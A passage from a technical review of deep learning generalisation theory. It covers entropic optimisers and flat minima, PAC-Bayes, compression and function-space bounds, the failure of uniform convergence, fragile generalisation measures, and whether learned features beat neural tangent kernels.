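
*Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues, 2020) tests Entropy-SGD and a related method, Replicated-SGD, on newer networks. Replicated-SGD trains several copies of a network at once and pulls each towards their average. This method follows from the definition of local entropy. For a whole number $y$, $e^{yF(w)}$ is a product of $y$ integrals, one for each of $y$ copies near $w$. Averaging over $w$ leaves only the copies and an attraction between them. The attraction grows during training until the copies merge into one network.

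With the same number of passes through the data for each method, the test errors were as follows.

| Dataset | Network | SGD baseline | Entropy-SGD | Replicated-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 16.5% | 14.7% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 13.1% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet-B0 | 20.5% | 20.1% | 20.6% |
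| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 45.2% | 41.7% | 41.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 41.4% | 38.6% | 39.8% |

This is better evidence for Entropy-SGD than the original image results, although on CIFAR-10 the gain shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.2 as the baseline improves. Pittorino and colleagues also measured flatness directly. They multiplied each weight by a random factor close to 1 and recorded the average rise in training error, which they call local energy. For ResNet-18, both entropic methods found solutions with lower local energy than SGD did. In a network with nine hidden units, small enough for them to estimate local entropy itself, training methods that reached higher local entropy also had lower local energy and lower test error.

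These comparisons do not establish the cause of the gain, because the methods differ in more than their preference for flat regions. Pittorino and colleagues kept the noise level at 0.0001, a level at which width has almost no effect in the formula. They also note that without the noise, the pull and the averaging, Entropy-SGD reduces to Lookahead, an optimiser that takes several ordinary steps and then moves the weights part of the way to the end point. Some of the gain may come from this two-loop structure.

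Researchers still use the concept of local entropy. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (2025) presents it with the original picture of a wide valley and a deeper, narrower one. Huang and Deng use it to interpret ordinary SGD, whose noise tends to drive the weights out of sharply curved regions and so favours regions of large volume. They also present it as an answer to the objection that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change the curvature without changing the network's predictions. Entropy-SGD's definition does not fully answer this objection, because it is based on ordinary distances between weights, which rescaling also changes.

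## Does a tight bound explain why a network generalises?

Theorists who derive generalisation bounds often hope that a bound close to the true error will also show why the error is low. Lotfi and colleagues claim this in the title of their paper on compression bounds. Others hold that a theory explains generalisation only if it predicts how the error changes with the data, the architecture and the training procedure.

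A tight bound does not necessarily explain why a network generalises. For example, a test on held-out examples gives a tight bound on a network's error but no reason for it. Conversely, a formula that always gave three times the true error would be vacuous for any network with an error above one third, but it would correctly predict how every change to the network or its data affects the error.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

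After the random-label experiment, many theorists switched from measuring the whole class of functions to measuring the trained weights. Their bounds typically used the distance of the weights from their starting values and the spectral norm of each layer, which is the most the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter checked whether such bounds fall as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, updating the weights after every example, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a wide margin.

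In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $m$. The bounds divide these quantities by only $\sqrt m$, so they rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, going from 128 examples to 32,768 would cut the test error to about an eleventh and make the bounds 43 times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but a sound explanation should not depend on batch size.

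They first considered a fairly harmless cause for the rising bounds. A network's outputs might be much larger near its training examples than elsewhere, even if the boundary between its classes is simple, and this would loosen any bound based on margins. But the difference between the average margins on training and test data shrank as $m^{-0.33}$, so it cannot explain why the bounds rise. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, also rejects this cause and attributes the problem to uniform convergence itself.

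### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a simple linear problem to prove that uniform convergence can fail. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label of +1 or −1, and $D$ noise coordinates, which are independent Gaussian numbers with variance $32/D$. The classifier's weights start at zero and take one gradient step on $m$ examples. The signal weights then point in the right direction, while the noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

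Suppose there are 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates. The classifier is correct when its output times the true label is positive. This product typically takes the following values, with random fluctuations of about 1.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

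The classifier has memorised the noise in its training examples, but this does little harm on new examples, because a new noise vector is almost at right angles to every training noise vector. It misclassifies about 4 new examples in 100,000. If we reverse the noise in every training example, however, it misclassifies all of these altered examples.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence guarantee with failure probability $\delta$ may fail on some datasets, but they must be the same ones for every classifier and have a total probability of at most $\delta$. The probability that it fails on either a dataset or its reversed copy is therefore at most $2\delta$. With $\delta = 5\%$, the guarantee holds on both for at least 90% of datasets. It must then cover a classifier trained on one such dataset and evaluated on the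 reversed copy, where the true error is near 0 and the measured error is 1, so it must allow a gap of nearly 1 between them.

By the theorem, when the noise coordinates greatly outnumber the examples, the generalisation gap is at most a small $\epsilon$, but even the tightest two-sided uniform-convergence bound is at least $1-\epsilon$. This holds even if the class includes only classifiers that gradient descent produces on this problem, nearly all of which are accurate. It also holds for bounds that give each classifier its own value, so using the norms of the trained weights does not help.

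Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points $m$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$. They then moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, because its boundary bulged around each training example. This part of the evidence is experimental, since they had no formula for the trained network. They conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale, which keeps the test error low, but have many small fluctuations that make uniform convergence fail.

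### How far the result reaches PAC-Bayes

The proof needs a classifier whose true error is much *lower* than its error on some dataset. An upper limit on the true error need not, in principle, account for this case, because it fails only when the true error is too high. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided bound. The inequality behind PAC-Bayes bounds limits the KL divergence between the training and true error rates, which is small only when the two rates are close, so it restricts the gap whichever rate is higher, even though the bounds look one-sided.

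In an appendix, Nagarajan and Kolter use this to extend their result to two methods of turning a PAC-Bayes bound on random networks into a bound on one fixed network.

- One method adds an allowance for how much the error changes when the weights become random. In the linear problem, the resulting bound cannot be much below $e^{-3/2}$, or about 22%.
- The other uses random changes too small to move any output by more than a set margin. The resulting bound is close to 100%.

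A bound of 22% would be very loose for a classifier that almost never errs, but it would not be vacuous, since random guessing between two classes gives 50% error. The main text describes PAC-Bayes guarantees in these settings as "nearly vacuous", a stronger claim than the appendix proves for the first method.

Neither result covers the non-vacuous bounds of Dziugaite and Roy, which apply to the average error of randomly drawn networks, or the compression bounds, which apply to a smaller network. In the linear problem, setting the noise weights to zero leaves an accurate classifier with only a few parameters, so its error is easy to bound. Nagarajan and Kolter accept this, but object that such a bound does not fully explain why the original classifier is accurate, and no two-sided argument can extend it to that classifier. They suggest that the successful bounds may work because compression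 or added noise removes the small fluctuations. They also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 follow-up to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, calls the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning for the older PAC-Bayes / uniform-convergence approaches". This is fair for bounds based on the norms of the trained weights, some of which Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro derived through PAC-Bayes, but it would be wrong about PAC-Bayes in general. The random-label experiment does not refute Dziugaite and Roy's bound, because its KL term depends on the labels. Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 theorem does not cover the bound either, because it uses random weights.

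But PAC-Bayes has not closed the gap that the criticism identifies, because its best bounds do not apply to the deployed network. Later attempts to derive one-sided bounds that escape the argument have had little practical success, according to another essay in the series, *The other paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026).

### Measures compared across many networks

A bound can be too loose to serve as a guarantee but still rank networks correctly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2019) tested this on more than 10,000 convolutional networks that differed in common settings such as width, depth, learning rate and batch size. The paper computed more than 40 measures, taken from bounds and earlier experiments, and checked how often each put two networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. Some measures of flatness did well, while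 several based on norms tended to put the networks in the wrong order.

An average over many comparisons can hide consistent failures. For example, a measure might correctly predict the effect of almost every change in width but get every change in learning rate wrong. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) therefore judged each measure by the kind of change on which it did worst. By this standard, none did better than a coin toss. A measure that predicts the effects of one kind of change but not another may only be correlated with whatever controls the error.

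*Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) proves that, in the overparameterised setting, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can be close to the true error for every data distribution and learning algorithm. Roughly, this is because the same training set and network can arise from very different data distributions. The correct labels of all other inputs might agree with the network, making its true error close to 0, or they might be coin tosses, making it close to 50%. The bound has the same value in both cases, so in at least one it must be wrong by about 25 percentage points or more.

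The same paper also covers bounds that depend on the learning algorithm. If the algorithm does well on certain distributions, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions. A tight bound therefore has to rely on some assumption about which problems occur in practice. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior supplies this assumption, since the bound is tight only when training on the data produces networks to which the prior gave relatively high probability. Being loose on unusual data is then not a defect, but the bound explains generalisation only to the extent that the prior reflects why training succeeds.

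### Measures that move when the error does not

Zhang and Luis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested for the opposite failure, in which a measure changes a lot while the test error hardly changes. One of their examples is the path norm, which is computed by multiplying the squared weights along each path from input to output and adding up the products. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on images of clothing from FashionMNIST. Under SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm began near 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not change in a consistent direction. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it above 100,000. The test error was similar in all three cases.

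To compare measures, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST with two optimisers, seven learning rates, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then took pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and calculated the typical ratio between the two values of each measure. A ratio of 1 means the measure had the same value in both runs.

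| Measure | Typical ratio at nearly equal test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.0 |
| PAC-Bayes measure adjusted for the size of each weight | 1.1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Original PAC-Bayes measure | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about $10^{28}$ |

Zhang and Louis point out that a measure can be stable without explaining generalisation. For example, the number of weights gets a perfect stability score because training cannot change it, but for that same reason it does not explain why a network generalises.

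Zhang and Louis show that a measure can change with the optimiser even when the function stays the same. This answers the objection that a measure should respond to the optimiser because different optimisers can find different functions. In many networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the trained weights by a positive constant leaves every prediction unchanged. They prove that, in such networks, training with a fixed learning rate gives the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and adjusted weight decay, but the weights in the second run grow steadily larger relative to those in the first. If they grow by an extra 0.01% per step, they are about 22,000 times larger after 100,000 steps. In an experiment on MNIST based on this idea, the path norms and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely moved.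 The rescaling method of Rouchouse and colleagues addresses a similar weakness in PAC-Bayes bounds.

The original PAC-Bayes measure also gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors on these datasets were very different. This measure is a simple formula based on the length of the weight vector and how much random noise the weights tolerate. Dziugaite and Roy instead optimised the whole distribution of weights, and their KL term differs between true and random labels. The audit is therefore strong evidence against the simple formula, but little evidence for or against the optimised bound.

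### What makes the compression bounds tight

Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, which combine the training error of a compressed network with a KL term for the length of its description. As they added training examples from CIFAR-10 or MNIST, the KL term stayed almost flat, while the compressed network's training error, which was large, rose towards the test error. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound is tight mainly because it starts from a large training error, and that it may reflect how good the compression is more than why the original network generalises.

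The bound divides the KL term by the number of examples, so even a flat KL term contributes less as the dataset grows. But if the term is the same for easy and hard datasets, its contribution shrinks at the same rate for both. Any difference between their learning curves then has to come from the compressed network's training error.

This criticism is less damaging for the compressed network than for the original, which usually has almost no training error. Lotfi and colleagues limit how many numbers the compressed network can use, so its description length can vary little with the data. If a short description fits the labels of MNIST better than those of CIFAR-10, that reflects a real difference between the datasets, even though it appears in the training error.

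### A bound on functions instead of weights

Valle-Pérez and Louis avoid many of these problems by placing the prior on functions. Two sets of weights that give the same predictions then count as the same function, so rescaling the weights has no effect. Let $p$ be the probability that a network with random weights labels all $m$ training examples correctly. This is called the marginal likelihood. For two classes, with high probability over the training set and over a random choice among the functions that fit it, the true error $e$ satisfies

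$$-\ln(1-e) < \frac{\ln\frac1p+\ln\frac{m}{\delta\delta'}}{m-1},$$

where $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the two failure probabilities.

The bound has the usual PAC-Bayes form. The posterior $Q$ is the prior restricted to functions with no training errors. On those functions its density is $1/p$ times the prior's, so the KL divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. The left-hand side is the divergence between a training error of 0 and a true error of $e$. With 10,000 examples, $p = \exp(-1{,}000)$ and both failure probabilities at 5%, the bound on the error is about 9.7%.

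A counting argument like the one for compressed networks shows that, for random labels, $\ln(1/p)$ averages at least $0.69m$, so the bound is about 50% or more.

In Zhang and Louis's tests, the bound ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly, rose as they corrupted more labels and followed the slopes of the learning curves. They also shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. Applying one fixed shuffle to all the images makes no difference to a fully connected network, so the error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14.2%. When they shuffled the training and test images independently, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%. For ResNet-50, which relies on neighbouring pixels, even the fixed shuffle raised the error from about 2% to 5% and the bound from 10.1% to 17.0%.

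Valle-Pérez and Louis also judged the bound by their seven requirements for a theory of generalisation. They found that it tracks how the error changes with the data, the sample size and the architecture, and that it is close to the true error. It shows promise on computation and rigour, but it fails to capture the effect of the optimiser because the formula contains nothing about how the network was trained.

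That omission also gives the bound an advantage in the audit, because a measure that ignores the optimiser cannot be unstable when the optimiser changes. Louis is an author of both papers, and Zhang and Louis acknowledge limits to the comparison. They estimate $p$ with a Gaussian process, the random function that a network becomes at infinite width before training, so the bound cannot reflect features that a network learns. The bound also applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, which may differ from the one that SGD finds. Its success shows that the architecture's initial bias towards some functions predicts many differences in error, at least on these small image datasets.

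### Soft preferences and average-case predictions

Wilson, a co-author of the compression bounds, defends them as explanations in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He argues that a model does not need a hard limit on the functions it can represent to generalise if it has a soft inductive bias, a preference for some functions that does not rule out others. For example, a high-degree polynomial with a larger penalty on its higher powers can still fit a complicated pattern, but the penalty favours a simple curve when one fits the data equally well.

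Such a model can fit random labels and still generalise from real ones, and bounds based on description length allow for this. On this view, the two parts of such a bound already explain why the network generalises: it has a low training error and a short description.

The pixel-shuffling experiment of Lotfi and colleagues supports this with evidence beyond tightness. When shuffling the pixels removed the advantage of convolutional networks, the bound changed for a reason that also affects the true error.

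The defence rebuts the claim that a flexible model must generalise badly. It leaves open why SGD finds functions with short descriptions, and whether the uncompressed network is accurate for the same reason as its compressed version. The second question matters because, in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, the simple part explains the accuracy but a two-sided bound cannot cover the whole classifier.

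Simon and colleagues (2026) prefer theories that accurately predict typical behaviour to ones that guarantee the worst case. For example, the learnability formula for kernel regression predicts both rises and falls in error as the sample size or the noise changes. A bound far above the error can be correct whether the error rises or falls, so it is harder to refute. Someone trying to understand why wider networks do better needs predictions of typical behaviour. But the formula offers no guarantee for any one network, and someone deciding whether to rely on a particular classifier may need that guarantee.

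An experiment could test whether a bound's complexity term identifies a cause of generalisation. Researchers would train networks with the same architecture, data and training error. They would then change only the complexity term, such as the description length, using several unrelated methods. They would predict the change in test error beforehand and check that rival quantities such as margin and flatness did not account for it. If the predictions held for every method, and a one-sided version of the bound covered the original weights without compression or added noise, the bound would explain why those networks generalise. If the test error stayed the same while the term changed, the bound would still be valid, but the term could not be the cause.

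## Does good generalisation depend on learned features?

The function-based bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis ranks image datasets correctly, although its formula does not include the features a network learns. Features are the quantities that a network's internal layers compute from an input and pass to its final layer. The NTK could explain most of generalisation if learning features matters little for test error, but if it matters a lot, the explanation has to come from mean-field theory or something like it.

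NTK theory and mean-field theory make different predictions about how a trained network compares with kernel regression using the network's own kernel, fixed at the start of training. In NTK theory, a wide enough network has nearly the same test error as kernel regression. In mean-field theory, the network can have a lower test error with the same data, because its neurons can align with the parts of the input that determine the label. This advantage depends on the task, so equal test errors on one dataset would not refute mean-field theory.

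### Convolutional networks and their exact kernels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, showed how to calculate the NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network efficiently. They compared these kernels on CIFAR-10 with finite networks of the same design, with 1,024 channels per layer. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the networks with squared loss and without data augmentation, weight decay or batch normalisation. Some designs end with global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. The table gives test accuracies.

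| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

With pooling and at least four layers, the networks are 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate than their kernels. Arora and colleagues conclude that NTK theory probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks. At three layers the kernels are more accurate, although the network without pooling never fitted all its training data, so part of its lower accuracy comes from poor training. Pooling raises a kernel's accuracy by up to 13 points, more than the gap between the networks with pooling and their kernels.

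Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) made a more detailed comparison in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. They trained their baseline networks with a small, constant learning rate and no regularisation, the conditions under which NTK theory should apply. On CIFAR-10, the result depended on the architecture.

- **Fully connected networks** did worse than their kernels, even with a larger learning rate, weight decay or early stopping. Averaging the predictions of several networks closed the gap, so most of it came from random variation between networks.
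- **Convolutional networks without pooling** also did worse at first. Weight decay combined with early stopping then raised their accuracy by 10 to 15 points, enough to overtake the kernels.
- **Convolutional networks with pooling** did better than their kernels. Whitening, a preprocessing step that reduces correlations between pixels, brought the kernels within 1 or 2 points. Averages of several networks still clearly beat the best kernels.

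Large learning rates and weight decay both take a network out of the lazy regime, and both usually improved accuracy. This is only indirect evidence for feature learning, since either could help for another reason. An experiment with shifted images gives more specific evidence. A convolutional layer shares its filters across positions, so shifting an image shifts its features. Without pooling, this sharing provably has no effect on the predictions of an infinitely wide network. Wide networks without pooling lost accuracy on shifted images as quickly as fully connected ones, but a narrow network trained with weight decay lost it much more slowly. The narrow network had therefore used filter sharing, which has no effect on the fixed kernel.

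Lee and colleagues also found that the NTK usually did slightly worse than a simpler kernel that describes a network with only its last layer trained. With pooling and data augmentation, the NTK reached 83.7% accuracy and the simpler kernel 84.8%. Training the earlier layers therefore brings little or no benefit if their features stay almost fixed.

Better-designed kernels can reach higher accuracy. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports 89% on CIFAR-10, matching AlexNet, for a kernel of the simpler kind with local pooling and mirrored copies of the images. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) describes a kernel with 87.9% accuracy whose finite-width counterpart reached only about 83%. The paper suggests that deeper networks may gain more from adapting their features, which fits the three-layer results in the table.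 Fixed features can therefore work well on small images, although the designers of these kernels drew on their knowledge of images.

### The size of the training set

Kernels tend to do best when data are scarce. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compares a 14-layer convolutional NTK with the residual network ResNet-34 on random subsets of CIFAR-10. With 320 training images, the kernel classified 36.6% of test images correctly and the network 33.2%. With 640 images, the kernel's lead shrank to 1 percentage point, and with 1,280 the network could do better.

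*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) reports a later crossover. A wide residual network and its NTK had similar errors on CIFAR-10 up to about 10,000 training images. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) also found realistic tasks on which more data reduces a network's error faster than its kernel's. A comparison at one sample size can therefore favour either the network or the kernel, and the sample size at which the network moves ahead varies with the architecture and training procedure.

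### Linearised networks of ordinary width

A finite network also has a kernel built from its gradients at the start of training, and researchers can test this kernel by training the linearised network. In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) did this for LeNet and AlexNet at their usual widths and at greater widths. The AlexNet task was to classify ImageNet images of snakes into ten kinds.

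| Network | Dataset | Ordinary training | Linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | MNIST | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet | Snakes | 53.8% | 35.2% |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider | Snakes | 57.0% | 39.2% |

The gap in test accuracy shrinks with width, as NTK theory predicts, but remains large on the two harder datasets. Each figure comes from a single run, and there were only 500 test images of snakes.

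These gaps, like the 34-point gap that Chizat and colleagues measured for a residual network, exaggerate the benefit of learned features because the linearised networks did not fit their training data. Linearised LeNet reached only 42.9% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. It has about 60,000 weights, but an exact fit requires matching 500,000 outputs, ten for each training image. Even with enough weights, training can be very slow. Lee and colleagues trained a linearised convolutional network with pooling for more than 10 million steps, and its training accuracy stayed below 90%. Its test accuracy was about 70%, worse than that of the corresponding infinite-width kernel, which they solved exactly. The 5 to 7 point gap in the comparison with exact kernels is a better estimate of what feature learning adds on CIFAR-10.

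### A target that depends on one direction

On some artificial tasks, learned features have a much larger advantage, and theorists can prove it. Suppose an input $x$ has $d=100$ coordinates and is equally likely to point in any direction. The label is $g(u\cdot x)$, where $u$ is a fixed but unknown direction and $g$ is a polynomial, so the label depends on only one direction in the input.

After training on $n$ examples, kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of the $n$ functions $K(x,x_1),\dots,K(x,x_n)$. The labels affect the weights in this sum but not the functions themselves. Now consider the part of the target that has degree $k$ and that no polynomial of lower degree can predict. It belongs to a space of

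$$N = \binom{d+k-1}{k}-\binom{d+k-3}{k-2} \approx \frac{d^k}{k!}$$

dimensions. Since $u$ could point anywhere, $n$ functions chosen without the labels capture at most a share $n/N$ of this part on average.

For $k=4$, $N$ is about 4.4 million. With 100,000 examples, kernel regression can capture at most 2.3% of the degree-4 part, and it needs at least 3.3 million examples to reduce the error on that part to 25%. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that any rotation-invariant kernel needs about $d^k$ examples to learn a polynomial of degree $k$. A kernel is rotation-invariant if it depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. The NTK of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant.

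A network that learns $u$ can greatly reduce this requirement. Suppose $g$ has a quadratic part as well as the degree-4 part, and a two-layer network's outputs start at zero. A rough calculation that ignores constant factors shows what happens in the first gradient step.

1. For a neuron with incoming weights $w$ and activation function $\sigma$, the gradient is proportional to the average of $y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x$ over the training examples. The label $y$ depends only on $u\cdot x$, so with unlimited data this average would point mainly along $u$.
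2. The quadratic part of $g$ gives this signal a length proportional to $u\cdot w$. For a random $w$ of length 1, that is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.1.
3. With $n$ examples, the random error in the average has a length of about $\sqrt{d/n}$.
4. The signal is larger than the error once $n$ exceeds $d^2$, which is 10,000 here.
5. A large step then turns the neurons towards $u$ or directly away from it. The network only has to learn a function of one variable, which takes few further examples.

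The requirement of $d^2$ examples does not depend on the degree of $g$. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) proved a more general result for polynomials of degree $p$ that depend on $r$ directions. As Göring and colleagues summarise it, the number of examples grows as $dr^p+d^2r$, ignoring the dependence on the desired accuracy.

Göring and colleagues also tested such targets with networks of four hidden layers. One target was a degree-5 polynomial that depends on 3 directions in a 20-dimensional input. Beyond about 1,000 examples, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude smaller than the NTK's. With μP, this threshold did not depend on width once the networks were wide enough. This fits mean-field theory, in which adding neurons to an already wide network barely changes training.

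### When gradient descent cannot find the direction

The calculation depends on the quadratic part of $g$. If the lowest-degree part of $g$ has degree $\ell$, the signal in the first step has a length of about $d^{-(\ell-1)/2}$, and it exceeds the random error only when $n$ is greater than $d^\ell$. A linear part would reduce the requirement to about $d$ examples. With only a degree-4 part, the first step needs about $d^4$ examples, which is no better than the kernel's rate. Longer training can reduce this number, but the theorem of Damian and colleagues doesn't cover such targets because it requires every relevant direction to appear in the quadratic part.

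Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz found a similar condition for inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. In the target $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$, the first term leads neurons to increase their weight on $z_1$. The second term then provides a clear signal about $z_2$, and the third does the same for $z_3$. If the target is only $z_1z_2z_3$, it has no term to start this process.

A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. Göring and colleagues print the condition as "at least one", but then any single product would satisfy it. The property is necessary and nearly sufficient for SGD to learn the function in a two-layer mean-field network with a number of examples proportional to $d$. However, the constant in front of $d$ can grow doubly exponentially with the degree, so the theorem is little help in estimating how many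 examples a practical task needs.

How well a fixed kernel performs also depends on the data. It can do well if the inputs vary mostly in a few directions and the labels depend on those directions. According to Göring and colleagues, Ghorbani and co-authors showed that this applies when images consist mostly of smooth patterns and the labels depend on smooth patterns too. In their own measurements, Göring and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 labels lay largely along the leading eigenfunctions of the NTK, while staircase functions did not. This explains why feature learning can raise accuracy by a few points on CIFAR-10 and reduce error by orders of magnitude on a staircase function.

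### Does the optimiser explain the gap?

*Infinite Width Models That Work* (Sernau, 2024) argues that an infinitely wide layer may not need to move its neurons, because it already contains neurons of every kind. The output averages over neurons, so doubling the output weight of neurons of one kind has the same effect as doubling their density. Sernau proves that a model with frozen neurons can reproduce any change in a smooth distribution of neurons by adjusting the output weights, and attributes at least part of the NTK's poor performance to its use of plain SGD instead of Adam.

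To test this, Sernau trained six-layer transformers on web text for 40,000 steps and varied their fully connected blocks. Blocks based on the standard NTK did worse than blocks with a frozen first layer. Neither kind learns features within the block, so a lack of feature learning cannot explain the difference. With an update rule modelled on Adam, the NTK blocks performed about as well as those with a frozen first layer. Sernau left open whether either kind would match ordinary, unfrozen blocks at greater width.

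The experiment shows that the optimiser can explain a gap between two models with fixed features. The optimiser does not explain the gap between kernels and networks with pooling on CIFAR-10, because Arora and colleagues trained their networks with plain SGD and solved the kernel regression exactly.

The theorem concerns which functions a frozen model can represent, not how many examples training needs to find the right one, so it does not refute the sample-size argument either. With Sernau's update rule, the prediction is still a weighted sum of $K(x,x_1),\dots,K(x,x_n)$. The optimiser changes the weights in the sum, but the limit of $n/N$ holds for any weights.

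### More feature learning does not mean better features

Features can change a lot without becoming more useful. Göring and colleagues distinguish the strength of feature learning (how much the features change) from its quality, which they measure as the NTK's test error minus the network's. They tested whether common measures of strength differ between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on shuffled ones. A measure that does not differ between the two gives little information about generalisation.

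One measure compares a network's NTK before and after training. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it did not separate true labels from shuffled ones. On a staircase function, it separated them from about 3,000 examples, but the difference disappeared when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, although the test error hardly changed. A measure based on the last layer's features also failed on both tasks. A third, based on how neurons share features, looked promising in the first layer but not in deeper ones. In one experiment with 20,000 examples, the test loss was 6.4 with shuffled labels and 0.0000002 with true ones, but the measure for the final layer did not reflect this.

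These results show that a large change in features is not enough for good generalisation. Networks trained on shuffled labels may also change their features to memorise the data. The results don't show that feature learning is unnecessary, since the same paper finds that networks far outperform their kernels on staircase functions. When the researchers measured how well the leading last-layer features matched the true target instead of the network's own output, the match did track the test error. This match measures the quality of the features, but calculating it requires knowing the target.

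### Do networks in the NTK limit learn features?

To support their objection to the label "lazy", St-Arnaud and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on part of a text dataset and measured how far the activations in its last hidden layer moved. The change across the whole layer had a length of 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at a width of 30,000. They argue that the change in each neuron approaches zero as the network widens, but the largest change in any single neuron rose from 0.096 to 0.138, so these two widths do not demonstrate that limit.

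They also prove that the similarity between two inputs, as measured by the last hidden layer, changes during training when that layer has a finite width and the others become infinitely wide. This does not conflict with theorems that the NTK stays fixed, because those theorems assume that every layer becomes infinitely wide.

Neither result concerns test error or the number of examples needed. Whether or not these small movements count as feature learning, the predictions in the limit come from kernel regression with a kernel that does not depend on the labels. The same is true of their result on depth and early stopping. For fully connected networks, the kernel is rotation-invariant at any depth, so the bound of $n/N$ still applies.

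### What would decide the question for images

The evidence favours learned features most clearly when the label depends on a few hidden directions that gradient descent can find through lower-degree terms. It also favours them, by a smaller margin, in deeper convolutional networks with pooling and thousands of training images. Fixed kernels do at least as well as learned features in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, and often when there are only a few hundred training images. Exact kernels require a lot of computation on larger image datasets. Lee and colleagues needed about 1,200 GPU hours to compute one with pooling for CIFAR-10 alone.

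A direct test would compare a network's kernel before and after training. Researchers would train several networks on one set of images, build a kernel from each network's final gradients, and fit these kernels exactly to a second set. They would fit the initial kernels to both sets combined, so that both methods use the same labelled data, and would tune and preprocess with equal care. They would also train ordinary networks on the combined data and average their predictions to reduce random variation. If learned features cause the networks' advantage, the final kernels should perform nearly as well as these networks, and their lead over the initial kernels should grow with the dataset. If the final kernels did no better than the initial ones while the networks stayed ahead, the advantage would have to come from something else in training.

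## Is it the optimiser, the flatness of the minimum or the architecture?

Many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly, but not all of them generalise. Researchers have three main explanations for why training ends at one that does. Gradient-based training may tend to reach such solutions, a tendency called implicit bias. Good solutions may be flat, so methods that find flat minima also reach low test error. Or most weight settings that fit the data may generalise because the architecture is biased towards simple functions, in which case the optimiser hardly matters.

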